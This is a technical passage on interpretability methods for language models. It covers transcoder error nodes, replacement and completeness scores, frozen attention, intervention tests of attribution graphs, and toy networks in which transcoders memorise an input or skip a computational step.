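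An error node represents the difference y − ŷ between an MLP's output and the transcoder's estimate of it, at one layer and one token position. This difference is a vector, so it can raise or lower a later feature's activation like anything else in the residual stream.

Take the Austin feature again, with its read direction of (2, 1), and new invented numbers. At the last word of the Dallas prompt, the MLP in layer 4 writes (1.0, 0.6) to the stream, and the transcoder's estimate is (0.7, 0.2). The error is (0.3, 0.4), and its edge to the Austin feature in layer 5 is

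0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.0.

The transcoder's estimate, the sum of its features' outputs, contributes 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.6. If the prompt's tokens add 0.4, the error node adds 1.0, and nothing else contributes, the total is 3.0. Without the error node, the total would be 2.0, and the Austin feature would be off if its threshold were 2.2.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, and Ameisen and colleagues write that they "pop out of nowhere". In the network, the MLP calculated the missing part of its output from the residual stream, which already held whatever earlier layers had written about Dallas and Texas. The size of the error node shows that something is missing, but not which earlier information caused it. If half of the error came from information about Texas, the graph understates the influence of Texas on the Austin feature by 0.5.

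### Scoring how much a graph accounts for

Losses like this compound along a path. Suppose the output token gets all its input from the Austin feature, the Austin feature gets two thirds of its input from a Texas feature and the rest from an error node, and the Texas feature gets two thirds of its input from the prompt's tokens and the rest from another error node. Then only 2/3 × 2/3, or about 44%, of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt.

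That 44% is the replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and not at error nodes. The completeness score, a more lenient measure, is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Here the output token scores 1 and the two features score 2/3 each. The weights are 1 for the output token, 1 for the Austin feature and 2/3 for the Texas feature, so completeness is about 79%.

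Published scores have a similar gap between completeness and replacement. For the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer network finishes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with their cross-layer transcoder. With single-layer transcoders, completeness is almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score falls to 0.37. Influence can be lost at more points on a longer path, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Draye and colleagues report completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

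These scores don't always rise when a transcoder gets better at imitating the network. Lindsey and colleagues gave some transcoders a skip connection, an extra linear route from the MLP's input to its output. This lowered the reconstruction error but generally didn't improve the replacement score on GPT-2. They suspect this is because the extra route also passes along the errors of earlier layers. In another test, they trained GPT-2 transcoders further so that the replacement model's predictions would match the network's. The mismatch in predictions (measured as KL divergence, a distance between probability distributions) fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues tried training on the replacement score directly and got unstable, noisy results.

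Both scores measure how much of the local replacement model's computation runs through features. This model is the version of the surrogate corrected to match the network on one prompt. A transcoder that reproduced every MLP output exactly would leave no error nodes and score 1 on both, even if none of its features corresponded to anything in the network.

### Whether the errors are noise

Reconstruction errors don't seem to be random noise, which a graph could leave out with little effect. The evidence comes mainly from sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders. In 2024, Marks and colleagues added error nodes to circuits built from autoencoder features, and Dunefsky and colleagues recommended doing the same for transcoder graphs. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the circuits stopped working properly.

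That result alone doesn't show that the errors carry anything specific, because removing any large vector from the stream might break a circuit. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced a network's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, then with random vectors equally far from the original. The reconstruction disturbed the network's predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. The same year, Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error. So these errors are systematic, and they lie in directions that affect the network's output. Transcoders are trained on a different target, so these findings are only suggestive for them.

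Transcoder errors are worst on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written in scrambled capitals, and it refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. This didn't surprise them, since the prompt was unlike typical text. A good average score therefore gives little reassurance about unusual prompts, which are often the ones people want explained. In their 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues also concluded that error nodes are "simply too prevalent" in many graphs to trace the important circuits. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) still lists accumulated replacement error among the documented failures of these methods.

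### Gaps that no node marks

Without its error node, the example graph would have edges into the Austin feature that add up to 2.0 instead of 3.0, and nothing in the graph would show that something was missing. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) may leave error nodes out of its graphs. It traces circuits in Gemma-3-4b-it, which handles images as well as text, and defines its graphs as containing tokens, active features and outputs, but does not mention error nodes. If the graphs do lack them, a reader would have to compare each feature's activation with the sum of its edges to find out how much is missing.

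Mazur and colleagues record truncation errors separately from the transcoders' reconstruction errors. Their graphs have a limited budget, so some features never get their own inputs traced, and the influence of these features is collected in truncation-error nodes. If truncation errors dominate a feature's input, more computing would help, but if reconstruction errors dominate, the transcoder is at fault. When Lindsey and colleagues score a pruned graph, they add each deleted feature's output to the error node at the same place. This prevents pruning from inflating the score, but the combined node no longer separates the features the researchers chose to remove from the computation nobody can identify.

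Inactive features are harder to mark. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and that features for familiar names suppress them. When a question mentions Michael Jordan, this suppression stops the network from declining to answer, but the graph, which includes only active features, omits it. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". That works well if someone already suspects what to compare. Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, so giving each one a node would be useless.

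### Why the network looked at that word

Attention is the largest gap that the graph doesn't mark. In the earlier worked example, a head gave "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.5. The graph uses that number but doesn't explain why it wasn't 0.1. Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

In one example, a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features at the earlier mention to the output, so it shows that the answer came from the text but not the more interesting part, how the network picked that word out of all the others. Another prompt asks when the Second World War ended and offers three lettered dates. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list, but doesn't show how the network knew that 1945 was right.

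An edge that runs through frozen attention counts as fully explained in both scores, so a graph could score 1 on both even if all the interesting computation happened in attention.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, set out to fill this gap. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, which depends on the stream at the current position (the query side) and at the earlier one (the key side). If x and z are those two vectors and W is a table of weights belonging to the head, the score is x · Wz. The researchers write x and z as sums of features plus an error, and multiply out. Each pair of features then adds its own term:

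activation of the first × activation of the second × (u · Wv),

where u and v are the features' directions. If a query-side feature has an activation of 2, a key-side feature has an activation of 3 and u · Wv is 0.4, the pair adds 2.4 to the score. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the method suggests that the heads combine a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the key side of the relevant heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names.

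Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and another set when it didn't. The researchers had guessed that Haiku would first work out the colour of a banana and then compare, but they found no clear evidence of that. Much the same kinds of features on "banana" fed into both answers, but different heads carried them. A graph that adds all the heads together into one edge could not have shown that difference.

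Information can pass between two transcoder features several layers apart through many chains of attention heads. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer's attention, five layers allow 13⁵ routes, or about 371,000. To find out which heads carry an edge, Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. This fills the attention gap but weakens the account of the MLPs, because edges through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt.

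Explaining the attention scores does not fully explain the attention pattern, because words compete for a fixed total of attention. If ten other words score 0, a word with a score of 2.4 gets about 52% of the attention. If one of those ten also scores 2.4, it gets about 35%. A full explanation therefore has to cover the words that received less attention, and Kamath and colleagues can find important cases of this only by hand. In the question about the war, they found that the heads attend to positions where "correct answer" features are active, but error nodes kept them from tracing how those features became active on 1945.

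Others have since built attention into the graph from the start. Neuronpedia, a website for generating attribution graphs, now offers "complete replacement models" from the OpenMOSS group for Qwen3-1.7B, in which learned attention units have their own nodes. But freezing attention is still common. Draye and colleagues do it in their 2026 library and list it as a limitation. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, also from 2026, opens with the claim that researchers lack tools to understand why a network attends to a particular word.

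### Sketches, schemas and boxes labelled "say a sport"

Error nodes make an attribution graph a mechanism sketch, meaning an explanation with gaps that we don't yet know how to fill. A truncation error is closer to a blank in a mechanism schema, an abstract description that can be filled in with known details, because the transcoder already contains the missing features. Frozen attention also makes the graph a sketch when the question is why the network used one word and not another, because the graph takes the attention pattern as given.

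A sketch can still be complete enough for a particular question. Suppose the researcher replaces "Dallas" with "Oakland", and the error node still adds about 1.0 to the Austin feature while the Texas feature's contribution disappears. The error node then doesn't help explain why the network answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", so leaving it out would be reasonable. If its contribution also disappeared, the error node would be part of the answer. Comparing the graphs for the two prompts takes little work and is more informative than a single score.

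The feature labels need the same scrutiny. The network completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and Ameisen and colleagues draw one path through a box labelled "say a sport". The box is a supernode, a group of features that the researchers combined by hand because the features play similar roles on the prompt. Grouping can be a good abstraction. For example, in a prompt about an acronym, three features respond to different forms of the word "digital", but only its first letter, D, matters.

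Like the verb "promotes", the label "say a sport" is exact inside the replacement model but a filler term as a claim about the network. It suggests that a single unit does a single job, but the researchers found no such unit in a similar case. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. The group labelled "Michael Jordan" includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. In arithmetic, where they could check a label against every possible sum, they found that a feature they had labelled as detecting sums ending in 5 was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

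The label on a group of features is easier to check when a stated rule decides which features belong to the group. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied whether Qwen-3 networks choose "an" over "a" because they already represent the coming word "accountant". They counted a feature as a planning feature only if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either raised the score of the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten strongest examples. The rule picked out much the same features as their search by hand. Other researchers can apply it to a new prompt and dispute the result, which is harder when someone has grouped the features by judgement. But the rule sorts the transcoder's features, and "accountant" remains a filler term, or placeholder, for Qwen until someone finds what in the network itself represents the planned word.

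## Testing an attribution graph by intervening on the network

An edge in an attribution graph is a claim about cause and effect. In the worked example with the Dallas prompt, an edge of size 3 runs from a Texas feature to an Austin feature. Halving the Texas feature's activation in the local replacement model reduces the Austin feature's input by exactly 1.5, because the edge was calculated from that model. The experiment would succeed even if Gemma had no unit for Texas. Kaplan and Craver's clause (b) requires a causal relation in the mechanism, so researchers have to make the change in the network itself and see how it responds, as Mazur and colleagues do with their image generator.

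*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) treats an attribution graph as a hypothesis that becomes a finding only after an intervention. In its example, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressed the Texas feature, inserted a California feature, and got the answer "Sacramento". That answer came from Haiku itself, and a replacement model that misdescribed Haiku would tend to predict effects that didn't appear. But the features that the researchers suppressed and inserted still belonged to the replacement model's transcoder, so Šekrst and Geld think the intervention reduces but doesn't remove the doubt about whether the graph describes Haiku's own mechanism.

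### Constrained patching

Features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) are awkward to intervene on because they write to many layers. The obvious method is to add the feature's write direction at each of these layers as the network runs, but this can count the effect twice. Suppose a feature writes at layers 2 and 3, and the network's layer 3 output is partly a response to its layer 2 output. Changing layer 2 then already changes layer 3, and adding the layer 3 direction changes it again. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

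1. Run the network normally on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a feature, or a group of features, and a factor by which to multiply its activation. A factor of 0 switches the feature off, and a factor of −1 reverses it.
3. Choose a range of layers. At each layer in the range, add the resulting change in what the feature writes to the recorded MLP output, and hold the MLP output at that value.
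4. Run the network onwards from the last layer in the range. The attention patterns stay as recorded, but the later MLPs recalculate their outputs.
5. Measure the activations of later features and the probabilities of the next token, and compare the changes with those that the graph predicts.

In the earlier example, the Texas feature had an activation of 4 and wrote (0.5, 0) at layer 2 and (0.2, 0.1) at layer 3. A factor of −1 turns 4 into −4, a change of −8. With a range of layers 2 to 3, the researchers would add −8 × (0.5, 0) = (−4, 0) to the MLP output at layer 2 and −8 × (0.2, 0.1) = (−1.6, −0.8) at layer 3. The Austin feature reads the direction (2, 1), and the dot products of the two changes with that direction are −8 and −4. The attention head passes on half of their sum, so the Austin feature's input falls by 6, from 3.2 to −2.8, and the feature switches off.

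This test nearly repeats the calculation that produced the edge, so it does little to confirm that the edge is real. The Austin feature applies a fixed read direction to the residual stream, and the researchers chose the vector by which the stream changed. Only the layer 4 MLP, which the range does not hold fixed, could make the result differ from the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct effects between features are "nearly forced to be confirmed" in these experiments, and that the result is guaranteed if the range extends to the target feature's layer.

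The test is how the network responds after the intervention. For the graph to be right that the Austin feature raises the score of "Austin", the network's MLP at layer 5 has to respond to the altered stream much as the Austin feature would. That MLP wasn't built with an Austin feature, so it could respond differently.

A longer range of layers includes more of the feature's effect but leaves less of the network to compute its own response, and a range that covered every layer would test nothing. Ameisen and colleagues also tried iterative patching, in which features inside the range can change as a result of the intervention. This captures more indirect effects, but the transcoder computes those changes, so its errors compound and the result is less useful for checking the transcoder.

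### Three prompts

The first case comes from the 18-layer research network. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the network finishes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each excite features that promote that word's first letter in the right position. These letter features then excite features that promote "DA" and "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues reversed one group of features at a time. Reversing a word's features suppressed the letter features for that word. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features that promote "DA", as expected if those features combine input from both words.

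Reversing the "say _A" group barely changed the score for "DAG" until the researchers strengthened the factor to −5. They attribute this partly to the group's size, since "say _A" has one feature and "say D_" has six.

The acronym graph also predicts where an effect should fade. The Analytics features work mainly through groups in layer 13 and above, so suppressing them should matter most when the intervention range ends before layer 13, and less as the range extends over later layers and keeps them from responding. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this by moving the end of the range one layer at a time. This test is more demanding than most, because a wrong graph could put the drop at the wrong layer.

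In the second case, the network completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. The graph has two parallel paths, one from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and the other from Jordan's name to features about basketball. The basketball features also lower the score for "football". Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group. Suppressing the intermediate basketball features also reduced the score for "basketball".

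Half of the evidence for parallel paths is weak. Attention takes information only from earlier positions, and "sport" comes after "Jordan", so suppressing "sport" could not have affected features at Jordan's name under any mechanism. Suppressing Jordan was a stronger test, because it might have changed the features at "sport".

The third case is the sum 36+59 in Haiku. The graph separates it into a path that computes the last digit and paths that estimate the size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the feature for either last digit, 6 or 9, they suppressed the features for "6 + 9" and for sums ending in 5, but features for a sum of roughly 92 stayed mostly intact. When they reversed the features for the approximate size of either number, the size paths weakened and the last-digit path did not. This is probably the best evidence in the three cases, because weakening either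 part had little effect on the other.

The answers are harder to interpret. With the 6 suppressed, Haiku confidently gave 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still correct, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if Haiku had added the remaining 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise skepticism about "such numerology".

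The graph implied only that the last digit would be wrong and the answer's size about right, and both 98 and 91 fit that. The claim that the remaining digit is doubled goes beyond the graph, and it was right in one of two tests. If each of Haiku's wrong last digits had been random among the nine possible, at least one of the two would have matched the doubling prediction about 21% of the time.

### Agreement across many features

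Three chosen prompts can't show how often graphs are right, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests. In one, they took the graphs for 20 prompts, switched off each feature individually, and measured how much the network's next-token probabilities changed. A feature's influence score, which adds up all its paths to the output, predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output. The direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

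They then tested pairs of features by switching off the first over a range of three layers, starting with the layer it reads, and measuring the relative change in the second. Across 20 prompts, the average Spearman correlation between the graph's influence scores and the measured changes was 0.72. This statistic compares rankings, so it would be 1 if pairs with more influence in the graph always showed larger effects in the network, and about 0 if the two rankings were unrelated.

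The correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that graphs rank influences sensibly, but it may overstate how well they capture causal relations. Influence scores have no sign, so the researchers compared them with the absolute size of the change. A pair would therefore count as a success even if the graph showed excitation and the network showed inhibition. Some pairs must also have had a direct link inside the range, and for those agreement is almost automatic.

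The broadest test compared the whole local replacement model with the network. The researchers perturbed both in the same way at one token position, then compared the resulting changes in their internal values at each later layer. They perturbed along a feature's read direction, along a random direction, or by changing an earlier feature. One layer after the intervention, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means right angles) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have an error of 0.4 (2 − 2 × 0.8), so at this distance the replacement model seems to get the size of the response about right and to err mainly in its direction.

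Agreement between the surrogate's predictions and the network's response then worsens with every layer. The predicted direction drifts gradually, but the predicted size becomes very inaccurate, which the researchers suspect is because the surrogate doesn't recalculate normalization. They conclude their predictions are reasonably good a few layers after an intervention and much worse many layers after it. An explanation that runs from a word in the prompt to the output depends on accuracy in the later layers as much as in the next one.

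Larger CLTs, which reconstruct the MLP outputs better, were slightly worse at predicting the direction of an intervention's effects and clearly worse at predicting their size. This counts against the idea that better imitation brings the surrogate's mechanism closer to the network's. Single-layer transcoders predicted direction about as well as CLTs. Their error was smaller one layer after the intervention, but in the largest transcoders it grew slightly faster over later layers.

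Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test on pairs of features in the image generator. They switched off one feature in the unmodified network and remeasured all the others in the graph. They judge the fit comparable to Ameisen and colleagues' result, though the tests differed. The 86 target features came from Mazur and colleagues' own case studies, which they say are not an independent sample.

These perturbation tests don't measure faithfulness in the older sense of the word. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call a circuit faithful if the network keeps its behaviour when they corrupt everything outside the circuit. For the words "The keys on the cabinet", they would replace the signals on every connection outside the circuit with those from "The key on the cabinet", and check that the network still prefers "are" to "is". This shows whether the circuit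 is enough to produce the behaviour, while a perturbation test shows whether changing one part has the predicted effect. A heavily pruned attribution graph could pass the perturbation test and fail the older one if many small features outside the graph mattered together.

### A test with its conditions set out beforehand

A flexible description such as "the network plans ahead" is easy to confirm if researchers decide what counts as planning after they see the results. Hanna and Ameisen define planning before they report any. They say a network plans if an internal representation of a word or idea causes the network both to produce that word or idea later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning).

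They give an example that would satisfy only the first condition. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin at the word "Texas" might cause the network to say "Austin" later, but it probably wouldn't cause it to say "is", which anyone could predict without knowing the capital.

Their simplest test uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which Qwen-3 should continue with "an" if it is planning to say "accountant". They tested five networks, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Where a network succeeded, they switched its planning features off, and where it failed, they multiplied the features' activations by 5. On prompts that needed "an", switching the features off made the networks worse, and boosting them made the networks much better. Neither change had much effect on prompts that needed "a", the more common article, which the networks tend to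 choose anyway. Boosting random features did not improve performance, so the gains depended on which features were boosted.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the effect was only direct. An "accountant" feature might write in a direction that happens to raise the score of "an", with no later step involved. When they repeated the intervention with all the other features frozen, the effects became much weaker, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. The planning features therefore seem to work largely by exciting later features that promote "a" or "an". Direct arithmetic can't guarantee this kind of indirect effect.

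Hanna and Ameisen had networks complete rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the activations of the original rhyme's features by −3 and inserted those of a new rhyme at 7 times their usual strength. The larger networks often switched to the new rhyme. Accuracy was about 40% for exact rhymes, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming without the intervention, so forward planning passed this test.

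To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word of each completed line and checked whether the altered line made the new rhyme easier to produce than the original line did. It mostly didn't. The largest networks showed signs of a trend in that direction, but Hanna and Ameisen report a lack of strong backward planning. Under a looser definition, the change of rhyme alone would have counted as planning.

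### What a successful intervention leaves open

Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention patterns in their experiments, so the network they test is not quite the ordinary one. If a feature mainly affects which words later positions attend to, the intervention misses this effect for the same reason the graph does. In the acronym case, the word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues think it may work mostly through attention, but constrained patching can't be used to check that.

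The large factors are a bigger problem. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their activation to change the output meaningfully, and they often inserted new features at well above their typical strength. They suspect that a feature captures only part of the mechanism it represents, so a stronger intervention makes up for the rest. That may be right, but a transcoder feature can't have a negative activation on any text. A factor of −5 turns an activation of 4 into −20, a change six times as large as switching the feature off. By the standard of Craver's checklist, an intervention of this size is contrived.

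Ameisen and colleagues also chose the range of layers where intervening suppressed the output most. With 17 layers to choose from, the largest effect will look better than a typical one. They call their validation "very coarse" for these reasons and because they usually changed whole groups of features and checked only whether the effects went in the right direction.

A different mechanism may also predict the same result. Suppose Haiku stores Dallas and Austin as a pair, and separately knows that Sacramento is the capital of California. Inserting a strong California signal into a question about a capital could still produce "Sacramento". The swap would show that Haiku can get from a state to its capital, but not that it did so when answering about Dallas. Suppressing Texas without inserting anything is a more direct test, provided the suppression is not so strong that it would disrupt either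 mechanism.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an intervention can produce the expected answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Their toy network has three hidden numbers and outputs a copy of its input. The first and third numbers equal the input, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second number plus the third, and the first has no effect on it, so the third carries the signal.

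With an input of 1, the hidden numbers are 1, 0 and 1. Replacing the part of this vector along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding part from an input of 5 changes the hidden numbers to 3, 2 and 1. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The intervention activates the second hidden number, which is otherwise always 0, using information from the first, which the output ignores.

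Makelov and colleagues reported directions of this kind in GPT-2, including in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. They argued that such directions are probably common, though they thought interventions on the residual stream were less prone to the problem.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues had counted a direction as illusory if its effect shrank greatly once they removed the part of it that later computation ignores. Wu and colleagues applied this definition to the third hidden number, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the definition would label the correct direction illusory too. They also thought the GPT-2 evidence was weak, because interventions on the MLP layers produced the expected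 answer at most 4.2% of the time and, in an experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair.

The reply weakens the definition and some of the evidence, but not the example with 3, 2 and 1. Wu and colleagues would call that example a fact about the network's geometry. But clause (b) depends on which route carries the signal on ordinary inputs, and the second number carries none of it.

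Transcoder features are probably less vulnerable to this problem than the directions Makelov and colleagues studied, because training fits them to MLP outputs rather than searching for directions that change the answer. Pushing a feature to several times its normal strength could still activate a pathway that ordinary text never uses. This is easy to see in the toy network, where the second number is always 0, but to check for it in Haiku, researchers would have to compare the internal states their intervention produces with those that ordinary text produces.

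## How a transcoder can match the outputs by a different route

In two experiments on small networks with hand-set weights, where the mechanism was known, a transcoder reproduced the network's outputs but calculated them differently. One transcoder memorised an input that the network handled like any other, and the other skipped a step in the network's calculation.

### A transcoder that memorises an input

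Olah describes the first experiment in the same note as his sorting comparison, and he calls the work very preliminary. He thinks researchers, himself included, didn't appreciate how much changed when they moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder describes what a network's internal values contain, and a poor choice of features makes that description awkward but not false. A transcoder describes how the network calculates one set of values from another, and that description can be false even if every feature is easy to label and the average error is small.

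His network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

If x_i is −0.7, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.7. The neurons for one number don't affect the output for any other.

Olah first trained a transcoder on lists in which each number was either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned almost exactly the network's own neurons. He then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again. In one run, p made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which adds

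p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are constants. This feature recognises p and writes p, and Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The network treats p like any other list, so nothing in it corresponds to the feature.

Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. On p, the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1, and it correctly writes a 1 in each of the first three places. The ordinary features for those three numbers have to stay off, or the output would be too large. In Olah's transcoder, their read directions had rotated away from p. The feature for the first number might read x_1 − 0.6x_2 − 0.6x_3, which is 1 when only the first number is present and −0.2 on p.

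The rotation causes mistakes on other lists. On the list (1, 1, 0), the rotated features for the first two numbers would each give 0.4, but the network gives 1. If most numbers in the training lists are 0, lists like this one are rare and these mistakes add little to the average error.

Olah identifies two conditions for a transcoder to memorise something that the network didn't. The training data must contain a repeated input, such as p, and the training must reward sparsity. Without a sparsity penalty, using one feature on p instead of three wouldn't lower the loss. With a penalty, it does. Each appearance of p then has two fewer active features, so if p is 5% of the data, this reduces the average by 0.1 features per input. The loss falls by roughly this reduction multiplied by the weight of the penalty. This fits Olah's finding that the product of the repeated input's frequency and the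 penalty's weight controlled whether datapoint features formed.

To detect these features, he used a measure that he calls crude. It takes the amount a feature writes along the direction of p and subtracts the largest amount it writes to any one of the three numbers. A feature that writes (1, 1, 1) scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73. A feature that writes (1, 0, 0) scores 0, because 0.58 − 1 is negative and the measure counts negative results as 0.

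A datapoint feature can be accurate. Olah thinks networks very likely memorise some of their training data, and a faithful transcoder should then have features for that data. The transcoder's outputs on p are correct whether or not the original network memorised p, so they don't show whether the feature is faithful.

### Matching how the outputs change

A small change to p does show the difference. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.9, the network returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the datapoint feature's activation falls to 0.9 and the feature writes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). In the network, each output depends only on its own input, so the Jacobian, the table of each output's rate of change with respect to each input, has 1s on its diagonal and 0s everywhere else. In the transcoder, all three outputs depend on all three inputs, so the part of its Jacobian for these inputs and outputs contains nine 1s.

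Olah therefore tried Jacobian matching, which adds the difference between the two tables to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖².

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between entries. In the example, six of the nine entries are wrong by 1, so the penalty is 6. Calculating the full table for every input would take a huge amount of computation in a large network. Olah instead picks a random direction and compares how fast the two outputs change along it. Averaged over many random directions, this gives the same penalty up to a constant factor.

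Olah uses the Jacobian because it is the same for any weights that compute the same function. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the sum, over active neurons, of each neuron's write direction times its read direction. Scaling one of a neuron's directions up and the other down by the same factor, or reordering the neurons, leaves the sum unchanged. The sum also varies with the input, so it carries information about which neurons are active together.

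In the absolute-value network, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, though the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated. Olah sees several problems with using it more widely. One is that a transcoder could match the Jacobian by learning features that are barely active but change very fast. At x = 1, a feature equal to 100x − 99.99 has an activation of only 0.01 but a derivative of 100, so it could correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to a penalty on the size of activations. The tanh penalty makes this harder because it comes closer to counting active features, and Olah suggests also penalizing each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

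Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. Suppose the network spreads one property over ten neurons, each of which also helps represent other things. When that property is present, the Jacobian has one strong component for it and nine weak ones for the other things. A transcoder that matched all ten would reproduce side effects of superposition, so he wants a closer match but not an exact one. He doesn't say how close would be enough. In large networks, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds that transcoders match the MLP's Jacobian mainly through features that resemble single neurons.

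### A transcoder that skips a step

Georg Lange and co-authors built a network with two steps in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). It calculates (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is either 1 (true) or −1 (false). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first MLP, in layer 0, has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
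g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

One of e and f is 1 if a XOR b is true, and both are 0 otherwise. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The MLP in layer 1 has a single neuron, which combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, layer 0 computes e = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, h = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and f = g = ReLU(−3) = 0. Layer 1 then computes i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the answer is true. If d were −1 instead, h would be 0 and i would be 1 − 1 = 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so we know where each one is stored.

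Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but no layer 1 feature was ever active. The layer 0 features produced the layer 1 output directly.

This is possible because a single feature can recognise a combination of inputs. A feature that reads a − b − c + d − 3 is 1 on the worked input and negative on the other 15. It could write 1 to e, h and i, so the transcoder would produce the answer without computing it from e and h. Four features like this, one for each combination that makes the answer true, are enough to produce i. The trained CLT used a messier version with eight features. Four corresponded to the true combinations, and the other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled what the first four had written.

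The CLT fails clause (b) of the 3M requirement, under which dependencies in a model must correspond to causal relations in the mechanism. In the network, i depends on the values layer 0 calculates. In the CLT, i and those values both depend directly on the inputs, and i doesn't depend on the values. Forcing h to 0 after layer 0 changes the network's answer on the worked input from 1 to 0, but the CLT still gives 1. Lange and colleagues report that cutting the link between the two MLPs breaks the network.

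Single-layer transcoders, one trained for each MLP, also reproduced the outputs perfectly, and they kept the second step. The layer 1 transcoder read only e, f, g and h, and was active only when the answer was true. It could instead have computed the answer from the original inputs, which are still in the residual stream at layer 1.

### Why skipping a step is cheap

A shallow network can approximate what a deeper one does, but it usually needs many more units. Needing more units doesn't by itself discourage a CLT from skipping steps, because the sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active, and unused features don't add to it.

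Each of the Boolean network's five neurons is active on 4 of the 16 inputs, so a transcoder with the same five units would average 20/16 = 1.25 active features per input. A pure lookup table would need 12 features, one for each input on which at least one neuron is active. But at most one of them would be active at a time, so the average would be only 12/16 = 0.75. The CLT that Lange and colleagues analysed averaged about 2, so training hadn't found the sparsest solution, and the penalty may not be the only reason the CLT skipped the step.

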